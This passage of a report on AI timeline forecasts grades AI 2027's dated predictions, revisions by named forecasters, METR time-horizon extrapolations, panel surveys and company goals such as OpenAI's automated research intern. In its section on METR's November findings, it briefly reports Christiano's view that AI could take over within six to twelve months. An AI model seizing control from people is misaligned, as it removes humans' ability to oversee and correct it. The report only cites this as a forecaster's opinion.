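This kind of error distorts estimates of ability more than estimates of its growth. If half of all passing solutions were unusable in 2024 and half still are, usable work has grown as fast as the benchmark score. The acceleration is not real only if the gap between the score and usable work has widened, for example because Anthropic recently began training its models more intensively on tasks like those in its index. METR's public evidence cannot rule this out, and the lower figure of 1.4x for all developers is a reason to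 take this possibility seriously.

AI might also speed up research mainly in areas where a computer can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities. An AI could become very good at making training more efficient, which could bring rapid gains in coding and mathematics while its judgement and its ability to learn in new situations improved slowly.

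Such a loop might stall before it produced a SAR, because a SAR needs good judgement about what to study. The loop might also overcome that obstacle on its own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovers how to build AI that learns from very little data and keeps learning after its release.

More direct measurements could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to measure how much each adds to progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling the researchers brought almost as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop the feedback loop soon.

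## How dated forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* predicted its first major milestone, the superhuman coder, for March 2027, so in December 2026 it was too early to judge its main forecast. But it also made many smaller predictions about 2025 and 2026, from benchmark scores to company revenue, and these can now be checked. So can several forecasts based on METR's trend, several predictions of a slowdown, and some goals AI companies set for themselves.

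### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each measurable prediction a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1x means events kept to the AI 2027 scenario's schedule, and 0.5x means they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading AI company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, or about a third of the predicted pace.

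| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the model, 0.66x the pace on the published graph |
| Largest training run | Substantial growth | Probably none larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

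Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress in February 2026 at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they did not want one subject to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI assistants able to use a computer would appear in mid-2025 and find few regular users. The scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage, putting it three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the actual lead among American companies was two months at most.

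AI's effect on the speed of software research scored only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point, the uplift in early 2025. They had published the scenario before METR found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The low score therefore reflects that early overestimate more than how fast uplift grew afterwards.

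In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027. They had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades are not directly comparable. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction would by itself have raised the average.

They said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although they thought AI was much more prominent than a year earlier. They had also expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects and prioritize getting chips by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. Their prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was more accurate, as the gap on the ECI was about four months. In the scenario, the leading company could keep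 out criminal hackers and disloyal employees by this point, but they doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic could yet.

By November, AI's effect on research had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is correct, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The swing is partly due to how hard the effect is to observe. The swing also shows a weakness of using a single multiplier to predict dates, because the pace can change quickly.

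The forecasters graded their own predictions, and several of their choices affected the result. For the time horizon, for instance, they could compare events with a typical run of their model or with the graph they had shown readers. But they published the figure from each comparison, along with a spreadsheet of every prediction.

Independent grading is scarce. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an online post from autumn 2025, found that the predictions for August had essentially come true by the end of September. A one-month delay about five months after publication implies roughly 80% of the predicted pace. The post describes these predictions as the easiest to verify, and its assessment is more favorable than the forecasters' own, which counted the large miss on SWE-bench. There is no sign that the forecasters graded themselves too generously, but nobody independent has yet graded the harder predictions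 for 2026 in similar detail.

The authors had also expected a pace somewhat below 1x. The scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, Lifland told AXRP, but that median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, meaning a roughly one in five chance that events would move at least as fast.

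### The project's published medians

The next table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each tier had a 50% chance of arriving. These are their overall forecasts, which adjust their models' results. For 2025 and January 2026, the dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which treats their earlier forecasts of AGI as forecasts of TED-AI.

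| Forecast made | Tier | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
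| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Alongside the November date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the project's forecasters gave estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance of a TED-AI before 2028. At least one forecaster's median for TED-AI was therefore again no later than 2027.

Lifland and Kokotajlo both pushed their dates back during 2025. Lifland added two years in July because critics had found errors in the first model and METR had published its study showing that AI tools slowed developers down. He added two more in November, when he saw early results from the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and he largely agreed with Greenblatt's more cautious reading of 2025.

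In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder (AC) needs from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The August changes were smaller, and the November revision came mainly from METR's work at Anthropic.

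### Learning, or a model that fits anything?

These forecasters gave dated reasons for moving their forecasts both earlier and later. Time horizons grew faster in early 2026 than the forecasters had assumed. Keeping a January median unchanged would have meant ignoring good data.

The size of the changes is harder to defend. Lifland's median for an AC moved two years earlier in the seven months between January and August 2026. In August he gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Three months later he expected a SAR, a more advanced tier, in 2027. In Kokotajlo's version of the model three months earlier, the speed-up that METR's estimates implied had less than a 4% chance.

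The forecasters had acknowledged much of this uncertainty. In August, Lifland's 80% range for an AC was June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's was January 2027 to January 2050. A two-year change in the median is small compared with either range. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. A reader asked whether another year of data would narrow such ranges. One of the forecasters replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that it should on average, but that the ranges could easily widen if AI seemed further away.

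Another possible problem is that Lifland revised his older forecasts too little each time. His median for AGI moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction only one time in 16. A forecaster who can see such a pattern should make a larger revision at once instead of waiting for more surprises. The move to later dates in 2025 broke the pattern, but all three revisions in 2026 went the same way again.

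The models helped their authors organise evidence but did little to narrow the range of dates. Lifland's judgement has sometimes done better than his model. In April 2025 the model's gaps method gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws. It did have flaws, though evidence from late 2026 makes the earlier date look more reasonable than it did at the start of that year.

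### Extrapolations and predicted slowdowns

Forecasts of the time horizon are easier to score because METR keeps measuring it. By November 2026, the best AI systems could do software tasks that take people about a working week, or 40 hours.

| Forecast | Made | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | February 2026 | Never above about 7 hours on METR's newer tasks |
| METR's seven-month trend | March 2025 | About 8 hours in November 2026 |
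| Greenblatt | August 2025 | About 15 hours in November 2026 |
| Cotra's first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Cotra's revised forecast | February 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 |

METR changed its tasks during this period, so small differences between these figures mean little. But four of the five forecasts were too low, including two based on a steady exponential. Exponential growth described the trend's shape well, and the forecasters mostly went wrong by assuming too long a doubling time.

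Cotra gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours at the end of 2026. The November result is already at that level, so her first forecast was low but not absurdly so. She abandoned it in February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She noted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 50 hours at the end of December, so she may have overcorrected.

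Cotra also put a 10% chance on AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her in January that this seemed high, and after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. In September, OpenAI's researchers were still setting priorities and deciding which results to pursue. If full automation doesn't arrive by the end of December, that will be compatible with both her 10% and a forecast of 1%.

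Greenblatt revised his forecasts in both directions too. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered this to 15% in August 2025, because large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced the jump he thought possible. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. One more doubling from November's level would reach two working weeks, and at the recent pace that would happen in spring 2027, about nine months earlier than he expected.

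By spring 2026 he had raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to a little under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains the main error. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long as METR's figure, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. In his own experiments, AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. An agent can write its own tests for such a project and keep correcting its mistakes, so one bad decision rarely ruins the result. He still found AI's judgement poor in many fields and slower to improve.

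Greenblatt's changes resemble Kokotajlo's, but the two are not independent. Kokotajlo credited a conversation with Greenblatt for part of his 2025 revision, and in August 2026 he partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland on how fast uplift was growing.

Predictions of a slowdown have a worse record so far. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog expected progress to plateau by the end of 2025 unless someone found another major new architecture, but the time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, in the three months around that date. Ge and colleagues put the inflection point in June 2025, and later models passed the ceiling they estimated. Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that the boost from reinforcement learning might fade within about a year, but the ECI rose slightly faster over that year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027, a period with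 another year left, and it is too early to judge forecasts of a slowdown after 2028.

### Forecasting panels

Groups of forecasters have made errors in both directions. Participants in the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, but the actual best was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Benchmark scores and commercial success evidently don't always rise together, so a panel may overestimate one while underestimating the other.

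Epoch AI's review of the survey found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath. But two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when advanced AI will arrive, because one thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things. The review concluded that having overshot was not a reason for forecasters as a group to change their views much.

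*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports far more cautious forecasts from an older survey of superforecasters, people with excellent records in previous forecasting contests, conducted after a tournament in 2022. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or an equally large economic change. They gave a 3.8% chance that world output would rise by more than 15% in a single year by then. Neither forecast has failed, since both run to 2070. But the superforecasters had no record of success over such long periods, and anyone who now expects a TED-AI before 2030 has to think they were badly wrong.

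FutureSearch, which contributed to the *AI 2027* timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected, partly because it thought companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to build AGI. Companies have since earned far more from AI, but much of that revenue comes from coding tools that also help their own researchers, so the two aims have conflicted less than FutureSearch thought they might.

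METR's November findings changed many individual forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Christiano, who gave the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Davidson found the speed-up much larger than he expected. All of them were responding to the same report about one company, so if METR's estimate is too high, they are probably all wrong. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

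### Company goals that have come due

OpenAI had aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. On 6 September it announced that it had met the goal, and Fortune (2026) notes that this was by OpenAI's own metrics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

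The company's data show that its researchers use AI heavily. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, while before June their total running time was less than the staff's. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. These figures measure use, and an agent may accomplish much less or much more in eight hours than a person would.

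OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half the successes needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little high-level planning. This fits the definition, because the intern works under direction, but the result might have been different if the definition had required several days of work without help. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be a harder test.

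In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such an AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work on its own for days or weeks, and a company could run millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Greenblatt wrote in autumn 2025, makes this prediction testable. The prediction fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, remote scientific work at most companies, or the great majority of remote office jobs. Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

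Greenblatt also worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. To meet that date, AI would have to make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and about 5 times by September. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of 4x in April and about 12x in the autumn, well ahead of that schedule. The AI Futures Project's assumptions imply only about 1.7x for May, which would be behind schedule, but Cotra's calculation of about 10x for the autumn would be ahead. On this measure, events have stayed much closer to Anthropic's prediction than Greenblatt expected. He had thought that AI might make research engineering twice as fast by early 2027.

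The next step on his schedule was for AI to do virtually all research engineering by December 2026. In November, Anthropic's announcement about automated research relied on models it expected to build, which suggests that it did not have such an AI yet. AI became good at mathematics early, resolving many long-standing open problems in 2026, but it is much weaker at open-ended research and at using a computer by looking at the screen.

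Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this had not happened. It also noted that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster at the time, even though AI probably wrote most of their code, which makes the share of code written by AI a poor guide to how much it helped.

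If powerful AI arrives by July 2027, that will be stronger evidence for Anthropic's forecast than a miss would be for Greenblatt's. Greenblatt put the probability at 6% and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. On those figures, an arrival on time would be about eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under his, while a miss would be less than twice as likely under his forecast (94%) as under Anthropic's (50%).
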